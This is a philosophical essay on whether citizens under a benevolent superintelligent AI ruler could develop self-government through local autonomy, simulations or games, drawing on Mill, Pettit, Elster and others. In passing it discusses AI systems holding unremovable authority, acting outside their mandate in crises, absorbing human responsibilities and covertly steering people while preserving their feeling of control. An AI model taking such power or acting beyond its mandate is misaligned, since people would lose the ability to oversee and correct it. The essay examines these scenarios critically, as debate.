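# Can people develop the capacities of self-government in staged or low-stakes settings?

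## What is being claimed, and what makes self-government real?

Self-government means that the people who live under collective decisions also make them, either directly or through representatives they can remove. Philosophers have defended it by arguing that people have a right to share in decisions that bind them, and that rulers who must face voters have a reason to treat them decently. They have also argued that settling common affairs makes citizens better informed, shrewder and more concerned for one another, and that people with nothing to settle lose these qualities or never acquire them.

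This last argument matters most where a ruler would govern better than the people could. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect such a ruler to become possible. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain. We can imagine an AI system of this kind that holds final political authority and is benevolent. Its taxes are fair, its hospitals have enough beds, and it sees a drought coming years ahead. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, lists a very similar case called the "Benevolent Dictator", in which everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. Whether anyone could build such a ruler, or know that it was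 benevolent, is a serious question, but we assume both here to see what objection remains.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a good despot stunts the people he rules, because few of them will bother to think about public affairs when their thinking can have no effect. He thought their moral capacities shrink too, because people come to care about a country by doing things for it.

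*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a version of the worry without a despot. In its scenario, a vastly more intelligent AI offers people relief from the fatigue of making decisions, from what to have for dinner to how to vote. They accept and become "happy slaves".

Sparrow's own objection differs from Mill's, though the two are easily confused. He draws on the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if they never use it. A kind AI would therefore still be a master, and the people under it something like pets. If Sparrow is right, this is true from the first day of the AI's rule, before anyone's faculties have had time to decline, and it stays true even if people grow wiser every year. Mill's worry is a prediction about what becomes of people, so experience can count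 for or against it. The reply below addresses Mill's worry but not Sparrow's objection.

### The reply in three forms

A benevolent and very capable ruler would presumably see the danger as clearly as Mill did and take steps against it. The ruler's defenders can describe those steps in three ways.

The ruler might grant *local autonomy*, letting people settle some real matters while keeping control of the rest. Mill considered a despot who does this. The novelist Iain M. Banks worked out a fictional model in some detail for the Culture, a civilisation in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats. Banks writes in *A few notes on The Culture* that any citizen may propose a ballot on any issue, and that if the issue concerns only part of a habitat, the people it affects vote on it. Machines usually carry out and monitor the result, with humans taking turns as liaison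 officers.

It might instead run *simulations*, which are working models of public problems in which people govern. A simulated town can go through a century of bad weather in an afternoon, and the people governing it can go back and try again.

Or it might set *educational games*, tasks with rules and goals of their own that need not copy any actual problem. Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, reports Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could design engaging tasks and challenges for people whose efforts it had made redundant, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". He is asking how to find a point in life when machines do everything better, and he hardly discusses citizenship, so a defender of the reply has to stretch the idea somewhat to cover it. Banks's Culture also has games of this sort, and diverts its megalomaniacs into very complicated ones.

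In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complains that the Culture's games lack "enduring consequences", and that giving people roles any Mind could instantly fill better will not give their lives meaning. He may well be right about what makes a life worth living, but this does not yet show that games fail to train people, which is the point at issue with Mill.

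A *staged arena* is a setting for self-government that a ruler sets up to develop the participants. Each of the three forms relies on one. A *low-stakes arena* is a setting in which a bad decision does little harm. The committee of a village cricket club is low-stakes but not staged, because nobody set it up to develop its members. A ruler could also stage an arena in which bad decisions do serious harm.

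### Four capacities

Mill wrote of intelligence and moral capacities. A finer division is useful because the conditions that develop one capacity may not develop another.

*Political knowledge* is knowing how public affairs work: who decides what, what the options cost, and who gains and loses. *Practical judgment* is the ability to choose well in a particular case, when the facts are incomplete and good aims conflict. *Public spirit* is care for common interests, including when serving them requires sacrifice. The *sense of being able to act* is the conviction that one's efforts can change what happens, which is close to what political scientists call political efficacy.

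Knowledge looks like the easiest of these to stage, since a teacher could explain river embankments to a class that never goes near one. Judgment seems to need practice and learning how one's choices turned out. A simulation might teach this better than life does, because a real embankment may face a serious flood only once in thirty years. It is less clear whether public spirit can be staged. If people come to care for their neighbours by weighing what those neighbours stand to lose, simulated neighbours won't work, because they have nothing to lose. But perhaps people grow attached to one another by working together on almost anything, in which case a game would be enough. Unlike the others, the sense of being able to act can be false, since people may feel powerful when nothing depends on them or hold real power without believing they have it.

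So a course could leave someone well informed and no more inclined than before to give up an evening for the town.

### What "real" might mean

Tisdall's *Should school students get a say?* quotes a 1973–74 statement by Britain's National Union of School Students, a union run by adolescents. Like Mill, the union argued that nobody can learn to be responsible without having some responsibility. Many schools could point to the school councils they already had, but the students replied that these were not the real thing.

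Critics of staged self-government tend to rely on the word "real", which can refer to at least four features of a setting. Any of them might be the one that helps people develop the capacities of self-government.

*Decision authority* means that participants' decisions take effect rather than serving only as advice. It comes in degrees. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung 2006) describes a spectrum that begins with forums where people expect no influence and attend to learn or out of civic duty. The spectrum continues with forums that have influence by changing public opinion, and then hearings where officials promise to listen but keep the decision for themselves. Partnerships come next, such as Chicago's Local School Councils, in which parents and community members govern a school jointly with its principal and teachers. Fung places the New England town meeting, whose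 decisions become policy, at the far end.

Legal form is not quite enough, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the possibility that people keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence. An example would be a council that adopts every draft the AI puts before it because no councillor can find the flaws. According to the same paper, people can have meaningful agency without supervising everything, but they need a practical ability to shape the aims that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements.

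The *stakes* of a decision are what could be gained or lost, and by whom. In *Recipes for Public Spheres* (2003), an article on how to design public forums, Fung treats participants' stakes and their power as separate choices. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance, he calls deliberation "hot" when participants have much to gain or lose and "cold" when they have little.

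People can have complete authority over decisions with little at stake. Suppose some parents let their children run a club in the garden shed. The children decide who may join and how to spend the biscuit money, and no adult ever overrules them. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, describes a similar case at Kingsbury High School in London, where pupils chose the decor for the new toilets. Sarah Purtil of the school thought the result hideous and said that the staff would never have picked it, but the pupils' choice stood. If the staff had liked the decor, nobody could have told whether the pupils had made the decision or only a suggestion that the staff accepted.

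An advisory vote on a war is the opposite case. In April 2006, voters in 32 Wisconsin communities considered referendums calling for the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq, and 24 of the communities approved them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wisconsin Votes for Troop Pullout*. Support in Madison reached 68%. The subject was grave, but the stakes of the vote itself were small because the results had no bearing on federal policy. A vote on a grave subject has high stakes only if it has authority, so authority and stakes are not fully independent.

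The British school councils were weak on both. Across decades of surveys, Tisdall finds that they discussed lunch menus, uniforms and toilets, while pupils rarely got any say in how their teachers taught them. A stronger case on both counts is the Culture in Banks's fiction, where ships and habitats voted on whether to go to war, and the losing minority declared itself neutral and stayed out.

*Absence of rescue* is harder to see from the outside. Rescue means that the ruler repairs the damage after the participants decide badly. It differs from *reserve power*, the ruler's standing ability to override the participants or take back their authority, which the ruler can use before any damage occurs. It also differs from low stakes, because a town that the ruler will rescue can still flood first. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example in which an AI foresees that someone will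 earn $999,750, wants that person to have a million, and hands over $250. The person appears to have earned nearly all of the money. But if the AI would have given the full million had the person earned nothing, the work made no difference to the total. On this reasoning, an AI that gave away a million outright and then left the person alone would have helped more and interfered less. Whether rescue is absent depends on the ruler's policy, including what the ruler would have done in cases that never arose, so a town may still be under rescue even if its flood wall never fails.

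The remaining feature is *what the participants believe* about the setting. Yudkowsky worries separately that merely believing help is reliable can take away the pressure on people to use their own strength. Beliefs and facts can differ in either direction. Tegmark's "Protector God", which Conn lists, is an AI that steps in only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships in the Culture "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers ask for more parkland, and that some players of the virtual-reality games forget there is a world outside.

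If people can develop the capacity for self-government just by believing that they govern themselves, a ruler could develop it in them by lying. Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just to think that they do. He is objecting to what people would lose, and the lie might still develop the capacity.

### A town and its river

Suppose a river runs through a town of 5,000 people and floods it badly about once in a generation. The town could build a high wall along the waterfront, which would be expensive and ruin the quay. It could buy out the sixty lowest-lying houses and let the river flood that land. Or it could build a cheap embankment that protects the centre but sends more water onto the farms downstream. The superintelligent ruler knows which plan is best. It also wants the townspeople to become capable of self-government, and it can involve them in four ways.

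| Version | Decision authority | Stakes | Absence of rescue | What the participants believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise on a computer model | None; the ruler plans the real defences | None outside the model | Does not arise | This is an exercise |
| Advisory vote | None; the ruler listens, then decides | Grave subject, but little depends on the vote | No; the ruler still answers for the result | We are giving advice |
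| Binding vote with rescue | Yes | Moderate: a flood, then repairs and compensation | No | Our decision stands, and help will come |
| Binding vote without rescue | Yes | High: homes, savings, possibly lives | Yes | Our decision stands, and no help will come |

Simulations belong in the top row, as does an educational game in which teams of townspeople compete to keep a model town dry. Full local autonomy begins with the binding votes. The last column assumes that the ruler is honest, but in each version the ruler could be deceiving the townspeople. For example, it could hold a binding vote and swear never to help while keeping the pumps ready.

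Comparing neighbouring rows gives some idea of which feature matters. The advisory vote and the binding vote with rescue differ mainly in authority, and therefore in the stakes. The two binding votes differ mainly in whether rescue is available and the town knows it. These comparisons are fair only if the townspeople get the same information and spend the same number of evenings on the problem. Otherwise, a binding vote might teach more simply because more people took part and had better briefings.

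Defenders of the reply would have a strong case if people who had only ever worked the computer model developed all four capacities as fully as people who had voted without rescue. They would also need to show *transfer*, the use in one setting of what was learned in another, because a town that is expert at the model but cannot manage its actual river has not learned to govern itself. Showing that people learn something from the exercise would not be enough. Mill granted that even under a despot, people develop some intelligence and practical ability through the ordinary business of life.

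Mill's view would gain support if the capacities weakened as the ruler removed authority, then stakes, then the risk of going without help. But his defenders have to compare staged settings with self-government as it actually exists. Even in a binding vote, one voter among 5,000 almost never decides the outcome. If so small a share of authority is enough to educate people, Mill's defenders need to explain why a well-designed exercise could not do as much.

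Practicing on the model could also develop some capacities but not others. If it taught knowledge but not public spirit, a ruler that relied on the exercise would raise townspeople who understood their river thoroughly but did not much care whose houses it flooded. And if the exercise worked only on people who thought they were making the real decision, the ruler would have to deceive them in order to educate them this way.

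## What did Mill say about a despot who lets the people manage local affairs?

Mill begins the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* with a common saying of his time, that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of getting a good despot. He thought this badly wrong, but for the sake of argument he grants the despot good laws, able people in the important posts, and taxes as light as the country's circumstances allow. Mill points out that this is a lot to grant, because the despot would have to know in detail how every branch of the administration was working in every district, and he has the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer. Even if he managed it, Mill says, the result would be a man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a people who have no need to think about them.

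No king has ever fitted this description, but a superintelligent ruler would, so the argument needs little adjustment to apply to one.

### What happens to the good despot's subjects

Mill's argument starts from the meaning of absolute power, under which the despot decides every public question, leaving none for his subjects to decide. The rest of the argument depends on two claims about people.

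Mill holds that thinking hard takes effort, and that all but "a few minds in a generation" make the effort only when they expect the result to have some practical use. He allows that under a despot some people will study science for pleasure, officials will learn the routines of government, and the despot may gather talent for his army. But he thinks everyone else will know about public affairs, if they know anything, only in the way that someone who has never handled a tool knows about a craft.

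Mill says the subjects could also offer advice, but even under a moderate despot only people with an established reputation could hope that their suggestions would reach him. This is partly because a king has limited attention, and a superintelligent ruler could read every letter on the day it arrived. But people also need some hope of changing the result, and the townspeople by the river have less of it than a king's subjects, because the superintelligent ruler already has any good plan for the embankment that a king might have overlooked. They can usefully tell the ruler little except what they want, such as how much they would mind losing the quay.

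Mill's other claim is that "the food of feeling is action." Even affection within a family, he writes, depends on what people freely do for one another, and someone with nothing to do for his country will not care about it. He considers whether religion could replace public life and decides it could not, because under a despot religion becomes a private matter between each person and God.

So the subjects lose political knowledge and practical judgment because they have no reason to think, and public spirit because they have nothing to do for one another. Later in the chapter, Mill also addresses people's sense of being able to act. He says the certainty that an effort will fail holds people back more effectively than open discouragement does. He even thinks a good despot can be worse than a bad one in this respect. A bad despot who has satisfied his own pleasures may leave people alone,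 while a good one insists on showing them a better way to do their own work. His example is Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV, whose regulations fixed the processes French manufacturers had to use.

Mill's evidence consists mostly of broad historical claims, such as that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too feeble to resist Tiberius. Some of it consists of remarks about "Oriental" peoples that are better evidence of Victorian prejudice than of the effects of despotism. His claim about thinking also looks too strong as stated, since plenty of people memorise chess openings or learn dead languages with no practical use in view. Mill's defenders need only the narrower claim that few people will study drainage that way. But that claim also suggests a remedy, which is to let people manage local matters such as drainage.

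### The despot who holds back

Mill writes that a despotism can avoid its own effects only so far as it "consents not to be despotism". He imagines a despot who keeps his power "in reserve" while public business goes on as though the people governed themselves. This despot allows a free press and free discussion, and lets the people manage local interests without interference. He might even surround himself with councils that some or all of the nation elects, while keeping the power to tax and the final say over laws and their execution.

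Mill concedes that a despot who let the people manage local affairs would prevent much of the harm that despotism usually does. People could become politically active and develop the capacities that public business requires, and public opinion would do more than repeat the government's views. Mill thus grants much of the local autonomy form of the reply.

Mill says only that nothing would any longer prevent the capacities of self-government from growing under such a despot, which is weaker than saying that they would grow. His concession also assumes that people both debate national questions freely and run their local affairs without interference. It doesn't support simulations or educational games, because people who work only with a computer model of their town's river are not managing any real local affairs.

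### Local business as a school

This concession followed from Mill's long-held belief that people learn to govern by handling local business. In an 1835 review of Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII*, he compares governing to riding and swimming, which nobody learns just by being told how. He argues that people will learn to govern on a large scale only by practising on a small one.

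Mill's main example is the New England township as Tocqueville described it, where two or three thousand inhabitants met to vote local taxes and decide on anything new. If the town needed a school, the elected officers called a meeting to explain the need and the probable cost, and the inhabitants chose the site and voted the money. The township had nineteen principal offices to fill, and an inhabitant who refused to serve paid a fine. Mill did not expect such meetings to work in England, where he thought only people with some private interest would turn up. He wanted elected local councils instead.

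In chapter XV of *Considerations*, Mill explains why serving on a local body teaches people more than following the news does. Between elections, most citizens can read newspapers, perhaps write to them, and go to public meetings. Mill valued these activities, but he said they gave practice in thinking "without the responsibilities of action" and, for most people, amounted to little more than absorbing someone else's thoughts. Members of a local body also have to act, and they cannot leave all the thinking to others. If Mill is right, the town's advisory vote on its river will teach less than a binding one.

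Because bad local administration does less harm than bad national administration, Mill concluded that local institutions could give more weight to educating the people who ran them. So he approved of low-stakes settings, as long as the participants had the authority to make decisions.

At the end of chapter III, Mill says that participation in even the smallest public function, such as jury service or parish office, is useful. He believed that lower-middle-class Englishmen who had served in these roles were "very different beings" from men who had only copied documents or sold goods over a counter. A juror has to weigh interests that are not his own and follow some rule other than his own preferences, usually beside people who are more used to doing so. Mill thought that neighbours who share no common undertaking of this sort are only rivals.

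His evidence is thin. He thought that Athenian citizens, who judged lawsuits and voted in the assembly, reached a higher intellectual standard than any other mass of people in history, and he pointed to the quality of the speeches orators gave them. The speeches are some evidence that the audience could follow a difficult argument, but they don't show where it learned to. For English jurors he offered only his impression, which researchers have since been able to test.

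Defenders of a superintelligent ruler can draw on another part of chapter XV, where Mill says that a school needs teachers as well as scholars. He thinks a local body made up only of ignorant people would teach its members little and would probably end up serving their private interests, so he wants each one to include some of the ablest people in the district. He also wants central government to teach, by gathering knowledge from the whole country and passing it on to the localities, which would apply it themselves. They would be free to mismanage their own interests but not to damage other people's. Mill borrows a comparison from the French writer Charles de Rémusat, who likens a government that tries to do everything to a schoolmaster who does all his pupils' tasks for them. The pupils may like him, but they learn little. Mill adds that a government which neither acts nor shows anyone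 how to act is like a school with no schoolmaster.

A superintelligent ruler that explained floods to the townspeople and then left the vote to them would follow these instructions closely, and it would know far more than any Victorian ministry. But Mill expected the able members of a council to learn from the others, who had local or professional knowledge, and the townspeople would have little such knowledge to offer their ruler. If they came to expect its recommendation to be right every time, they might stop thinking once they had heard it.

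Tocqueville, in passages that Mill quotes with approval, was less hopeful that a ruler could set up local self-government from above. He thought New Englanders were attached to their township because it was independent and powerful, and that people's affections seldom settle "but where there is power". The township managed only a small range of affairs, but nobody restrained it within that range. He also thought local freedom usually grows by itself over a long time, and that an enlightened society finds it harder to introduce than a rough one does, because an enlightened society is disgusted by a village's first blunders and tends to give up before the experiment is complete. A superintelligent ruler would notice more blunders than anybody, though it might also be more patient.

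### A ruler nobody can overthrow

After this concession, Mill argues that the arrangement would not last. With a free press, people will express opinions about the government, and some will be hostile. If the majority comes to oppose the despot and he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king, a sort of first minister whom nobody can dismiss. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or live with a permanent conflict "which can have but one possible ending". He would eventually have to submit or make room for someone who would.

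Mill could be confident of this because a human despot depends on other humans. In chapter XVI he says that the only reliable last defence against a despotic government is the army's sympathy with the people. Austria had weakened this defence by keeping its Hungarian regiments in Italy and its Italian ones in Hungary. In *On Liberty* (1859) Mill says that the Czar can send any of his officials to Siberia but cannot govern without them, since they can veto any decree by not carrying it out. A superintelligent ruler whose machines do the policing and the paperwork would not need soldiers or clerks. So the conflict would not have to end as Mill predicts, and might not end at all.

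Part of the argument doesn't depend on the threat of revolt. When the people and the ruler disagree, one side has to prevail. If the people prevail, the ruler's better judgment is wasted, and Mill remarks that a despotism that kept giving way would have few of the supposed advantages of absolute monarchy. If the ruler prevails, the people learn that their opinion counts only when it matches the ruler's. A benevolent ruler might well accept having its judgment wasted on parks and drains but not on epidemics. This doesn't refute the reply, but it means that how far the people could develop would depend on how much the ruler was willing to let them get wrong.

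### Liberty on sufferance

Mill also objects that however much liberty the citizens enjoyed in practice, they "could never forget that they held it on sufferance", because the ruler could take it back at any moment. In law they would still be slaves, though of a prudent or indulgent master. This objection holds even if nobody can overthrow the ruler, and in that case the people's position is even more precarious.

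Mill's complaint could be about people's development or about their freedom. He distinguishes the two in *On Liberty*, where he recommends juries, local government and voluntary associations as a mental education for citizens, even where officials would do the particular job better. He says these are "questions of development" with only a remote connection to liberty. The comparison with slaves seems to be mainly about liberty, since the subjects' legal position doesn't depend on whether they are growing wiser.

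Republican philosophers have since built a theory of freedom around almost the same image. Their standard example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is slaves whose generally well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. The slaves are still unfree under Pettit's definition, which Sparrow uses to argue against a friendly AI. Pettit calls freedom in this sense non-domination. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he traces it to Rome, where being free meant having no *dominus*, or master.

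Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent authority much more limited than the ruler we are considering. It has a constitutional mandate for particular tasks, and human governments keep every power they have not delegated to it. They can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. The AI still fails the test, even though Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

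The reason is the gap in ability. If a central bank has too much unchecked power, republicans recommend reforms such as a tighter mandate or closer oversight. These can work because legislators understand enough about central banking to judge the bank and overrule it. If the AI dominates people because it is far more capable than they are, redesigning the institution does not remove the cause, and a legal right to overrule the AI is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. Rost concludes that Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds, and that the superintelligent case probably calls for new theory.

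This result does not settle Mill's prediction about what becomes of people. Rost judges the AI's authority on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, non-domination, whether decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them, and resilience when things go wrong. Rost mentions effects on human agency and development as a plausible further dimension, but leaves them out to concentrate on conditions that people already expect bodies such as central banks to meet.

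Mill feared that the ruler would take back the people's liberty, but the people might hand it over themselves. Rost's analysis also describes how lower governments can lose responsibilities without the AI seizing them. Legislatures see how well the AI performs and vote to give it more to do. In a crisis it acts outside its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the intervention worked. It can also point out, often correctly, that a supposedly local matter affects others, as the river town's embankment affects the farms downstream. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they could leave the town with nothing on which to practise self-government.

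The sufferance objection also applies to people's development. Mill says that people could "never forget" their position, and he thought it discouraging to be left out of the constitution. He reserves the "maximum of the invigorating effect of freedom" for people who are, or expect to become, full citizens. This is a claim about degree, so others could still develop a great deal.

Mill's own views about local government make this claim harder to defend. Parliament gave English town councils their powers and could take them away. Mill was willing to let the central authority dissolve a council in an extreme case, though not appoint its members or suspend the institution. He did not think this stopped the councils from training people in self-government. A defender of Mill can reply that Parliament answered to voters, including many of the same people who elected the councils, whereas the superintelligent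 ruler answers to nobody. That difference is real, but Mill does not establish how much people would feel it when making decisions about local matters such as drains.

### When educated people ask for control

Mill's last rejoinder concerns a despot who sets out to educate his people. Mill says that doing this properly would be the best excuse for the despot's rule, but that any education that makes people more than machines will eventually lead them to claim control of their own actions. He points out that Jesuits had taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy. Although Mill considered an individual Jesuit the abject slave of his order, he thought even a Jesuit education had been real enough to give its pupils an appetite for freedom. He adds that a popular education fails if it prepares people for any condition except the one it will make them want.

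This reply depends on the people's education having worked, so it cannot show that staged self-government fails to develop them. For a human despot, it was also a warning that the people he educated would one day get rid of him. A superintelligent ruler would not need to fear that, but it would have to decide what to do when they asked for control. If it agreed, it would no longer be the ruler. If it refused, people would have abilities they could not fully use, and by Mill's own account of why people think, those abilities might then weaken.

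It could also teach people not to ask. In *On Liberty*, Mill warns that a general state education moulds people to be alike, in whatever shape pleases those in power, and that the better it works, the more it becomes "a despotism over the mind". A superintelligent teacher would presumably be very good at this moulding, but Mill would not have counted the result as a real education.

Mill's prediction is uncertain. He supports it with one example, and most of the Jesuits' pupils did not become famous philosophers. People can also enjoy using an ability without wanting the final say. A keen amateur pilot can be happy to let the airline captain fly. Townspeople who had learned to make good decisions about rivers might sensibly conclude that the ruler should look after the dam upstream. But if generations of people ran their local councils well and nobody ever asked for a larger say, we would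 have some reason to question what they were learning from running them.

### The despot who works toward an end

Mill did accept despotism in some circumstances. He said that a free people facing an extreme emergency may appoint a temporary dictator if he uses all his power to remove the obstacles to their freedom, as Solon did in Athens and Pittacus in Mytilene. He also thought that some peoples were not yet ready for representative government and needed a ruler to prepare them. He compared such rule to leading-strings, the reins once used to hold up a child learning to walk, and said it was acceptable only as a means of gradually teaching the people to walk alone.

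Chiu and Taylor (2011), in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, piece together a fuller theory from Mill's writings. On their reading, a despotism of this sort is legitimate only if it works toward its own end, by changing institutions in an order that also changes people's characters. The ruler first imposes peace, under which people learn obedience and steady work. He then gives peasants secure land at a fixed rent. They keep anything they produce beyond the rent, so they learn to plan and save. Next he enlists his subjects against local lords, which teaches them to resist tyranny and to consider interests beyond those of their own village. Finally he calls their representatives to advise him, and they carry home what they have learned. His task ends when the constitution gives those representatives real power.

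Some of these lessons come before people have any political authority. The peasants learn from decisions about their own fields, where they bear the consequences, and the representatives learn while they are only advisers. So Mill thought that even an advisory body could educate people, at least as a step toward something more.

Chiu and Taylor find Mill much less convincing on why any despot would do all this. One answer they draw from his work is that a king who needs help against his lords has a reason to strengthen his subjects, even if his heirs regret it. Mill's other answer was to trust expert administrators, such as those of the East India Company, where he had worked. Chiu and Taylor object that competitive examinations select officials for cleverness, and that Mill gives no good reason to expect clever officials to be disinterested as well. Colonial attempts to teach local self-government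 show how some of these officials behaved.

We have assumed that the superintelligent ruler is benevolent, so the problem of motive does not arise in the same form. But the ruler also has no rival lords or neighbouring kings who give it a reason to strengthen its subjects, so whether it strengthens them depends on its keeping to that purpose.

Somebody must also decide when the people are ready to govern themselves. Mill's standard, as Chiu and Taylor explain it, is whether persuasion and free and equal discussion can improve them. Mill denied that whole colonised peoples met this seemingly modest standard. *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations* argues that he extended similar reasoning to Britain, presenting much of the lower classes as domestic barbarians or semi-barbarians whose political influence needed limits. A superintelligent ruler would have an even easier excuse for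 delay, because it could always show that the people would govern less well than it does. They would never be ready if they had to match the ruler. But by Mill's stated standard, people who already hold elections and argue about them are ready now, and only an emergency could excuse ruling them.

Expecting the ruler to leave also affects how much people develop in the meantime, if Mill is right that looking forward to full citizenship can invigorate people as much as having it. Suppose the ruler lets the river town run its parks and drains for twenty years and then leaves it to govern itself. The townspeople have a reason to learn more than parks and drains require, because they will one day need it, and they would not have that reason if the ruler never meant to leave.

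## Can an activity develop people if that is its only purpose?

A ruler that plans to stay in power cannot tell the townspeople that they will soon need the skills they learn from running the parks and drains. It could also run the drains better itself, so if it sets up a town council anyway, it presumably does so to benefit the councillors. The political theorist Jon Elster argued in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that justifying an institution this way is self-defeating.

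### The Chartists and the chess player

Elster compares three views of politics. The first is that politics adds up people's private wants, much as a market does. The second is that it is a public argument that ought to end in agreement. The third, which he traces from Mill to the political theorist Carole Pateman and criticizes here, is that the point of politics is to transform and educate the people who take part. He accepts that politics can do this, but he calls the benefits *essentially* by-products, because they come to people who are trying to achieve something else and would "evaporate" if people made them the main purpose.

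Elster's main example is a remark by the historian E. P. Thompson, printed in the Sunday Times in 1980. Asked whether he really believed a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact, Thompson said that this wasn't the point, and that the rally showed democracy was alive and gave people self-respect. He added that "Chartism was terribly good for the Chartists", although they never got their Charter. The Chartists were British working people who campaigned from the late 1830s for a charter that would have given every man the vote. Elster replies that no Chartist would have said that winning wasn't the point. He argues that they campaigned seriously because they thought they might win, and that their self-respect came from that seriousness.

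Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions, so on Elster's own account people can gain a good deal from a political effort that fails, provided they care about its goal and have some hope of reaching it. Elster doesn't show that people who marched for Thompson's reasons gained nothing, and some of them may have gained plenty of self-respect.

He thinks art, science, athletics and chess work the same way. They can be deeply satisfying to someone who is trying to get something right or to beat an opponent. But a chess player who claims to play for elegance rather than to win is in "narcissistic bad faith", because a move can be elegant only as a way of winning.

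### What to tell the jurors

Elster sees nothing wrong with admiring an institution for its by-products after the fact and from a distance, as Tocqueville did. Tocqueville calls the jury "above all a political institution" in *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, a passage from *Democracy in America*, and says its effect on society matters much more than its effect on court decisions. He also wrote that he did not know whether juries helped the parties in a civil case, but he was sure they helped the jurors.

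The difficulty comes when someone uses the same reason to argue publicly for an institution beforehand. In a later paper, *Publicity and Secrecy in Jury Proceedings*, Elster says that nobody could publicly defend the jury system with Tocqueville's remark, whether or not it is correct. If jurors heard that courts preferred them to professional judges mainly because the work would improve their characters, they might lose the motivation to do it well. Elster allows that the people who write a constitution may secretly hope for such effects, but he thinks they cannot coherently say so in public.

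This seems too strong. Tocqueville's views on juries have been in print since 1835, and Arizona State University reprints the passage with an introduction that describes jury service as a valuable civic education. A student who reads this and later sits on a jury seems very unlikely to care less about whether the defendant is guilty, because the defendant may still go to prison.

So telling people about a by-product probably does little harm when they have another good reason to make an effort. Elster's worry is more convincing if the by-product is the only reason anyone can give them.

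### The designer's aim and the councillor's aim

A superintelligent ruler's council might seem to be in this position. Unlike a Victorian councillor working on sewers, a councillor in the river town can't tell herself that somebody has to do the work. If she asks why the town doesn't just use the ruler's plan, an honest ruler will have to say that making plans is good for her. She may then wonder why she should stay late to argue about the width of a culvert.

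But while doing an activity, people can act for reasons other than the one it was set up for, even if nobody has deceived them about its purpose. A driving lesson is set up only to teach the learner, and both she and the instructor know this. If a child runs into the road, the learner still brakes for the child's sake, not to improve her driving.

A council with decision authority could work in the same way. Suppose the ruler announces that it has handed over the drains to train the councillors, and that it will build whatever they choose. If they choose too narrow a culvert, somebody's kitchen will still flood. A councillor who wants to keep the kitchen dry has the kind of serious purpose Elster asks for. His argument applies much better to the exercise on the computer model, where no kitchen will flood. It also applies somewhat to the advisory vote if the ruler would choose the same plan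 whatever the townspeople said.

The binding council has a different problem, because a councillor will always have the ruler to consult, whereas the learner will one day have to drive alone. If she wants to protect her neighbour's kitchen, she should ask the ruler how wide the culvert should be and copy down the answer. The more public-spirited she is, the more reason she has to do this. The ruler could refuse to tell her, but then she would know that it was risking the kitchen for the sake of her education, and the neighbour might object.

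Some decisions avoid this problem because the right answer depends on what the townspeople want. If they are choosing between a market and a row of trees on the quay, the ruler has no better answer to keep from them. The ruler could perhaps survey them, but Elster doubts that people's existing wishes are a good enough guide. He cites the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People who have long lived under a ruler may similarly have stopped wanting what they could not get. Elster is also largely sympathetic to the view, which he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that people can improve their preferences by arguing about them in public. So a council deciding about the quay would have a purpose besides improving its members, and the ruler could say so openly.

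### Taking up unnecessary obstacles

Philosophers of games offer a reply that does not need any real drains. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." C. Thi Nguyen's *Games and the art of agency* (2019) explains the fuller definition using basketball. The players have a goal, getting the ball through the hoop, that one can describe without mentioning any rules. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of achieving it, such as coming back after hours with a ladder. The players accept both the goal and the rules because they want the activity that these make possible, and putting a ball through a hoop has almost no value otherwise.

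Nguyen distinguishes *achievement play*, in which people play because they want to win or want what winning brings, from *striving play", in which they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He and his wife took up racquetball for health and enjoyment, and he tries hard to beat her. But if a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could sensibly refuse, because his games with his wife would become one-sided. Some party games, such as Twister, make sense only as striving play. The best part of Twister is when everybody falls over, but this is funny only if they were trying to stay up.

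Nguyen partly agrees with Elster, since he thinks that players who want an absorbing struggle have to put that purpose out of mind. A friend of his was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who kept giving his father cash so that he could go on bankrupting him. If players always remembered that they were there for the struggle, the boy's behaviour would be rational. They would avoid winning too soon, and the game would no longer absorb them. So for an evening they treat winning as though it mattered in itself. Nguyen calls such a goal a *disposable end*. Players can care intensely about who has the most green tokens, then stop caring when the game is over.

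Elster's own chess example supports this reply. He uses it to show that an activity benefits people only if it has a serious goal. But checkmate matters only because the players have agreed to treat it as if it did, and it benefits nobody outside the game. The goal must be something other than the benefit, and players must be able to succeed or fail at it, but it need not be important in itself. Elster may well be right that a player has to aim at winning during the game, but it doesn't follow that she must have started playing in order to win.

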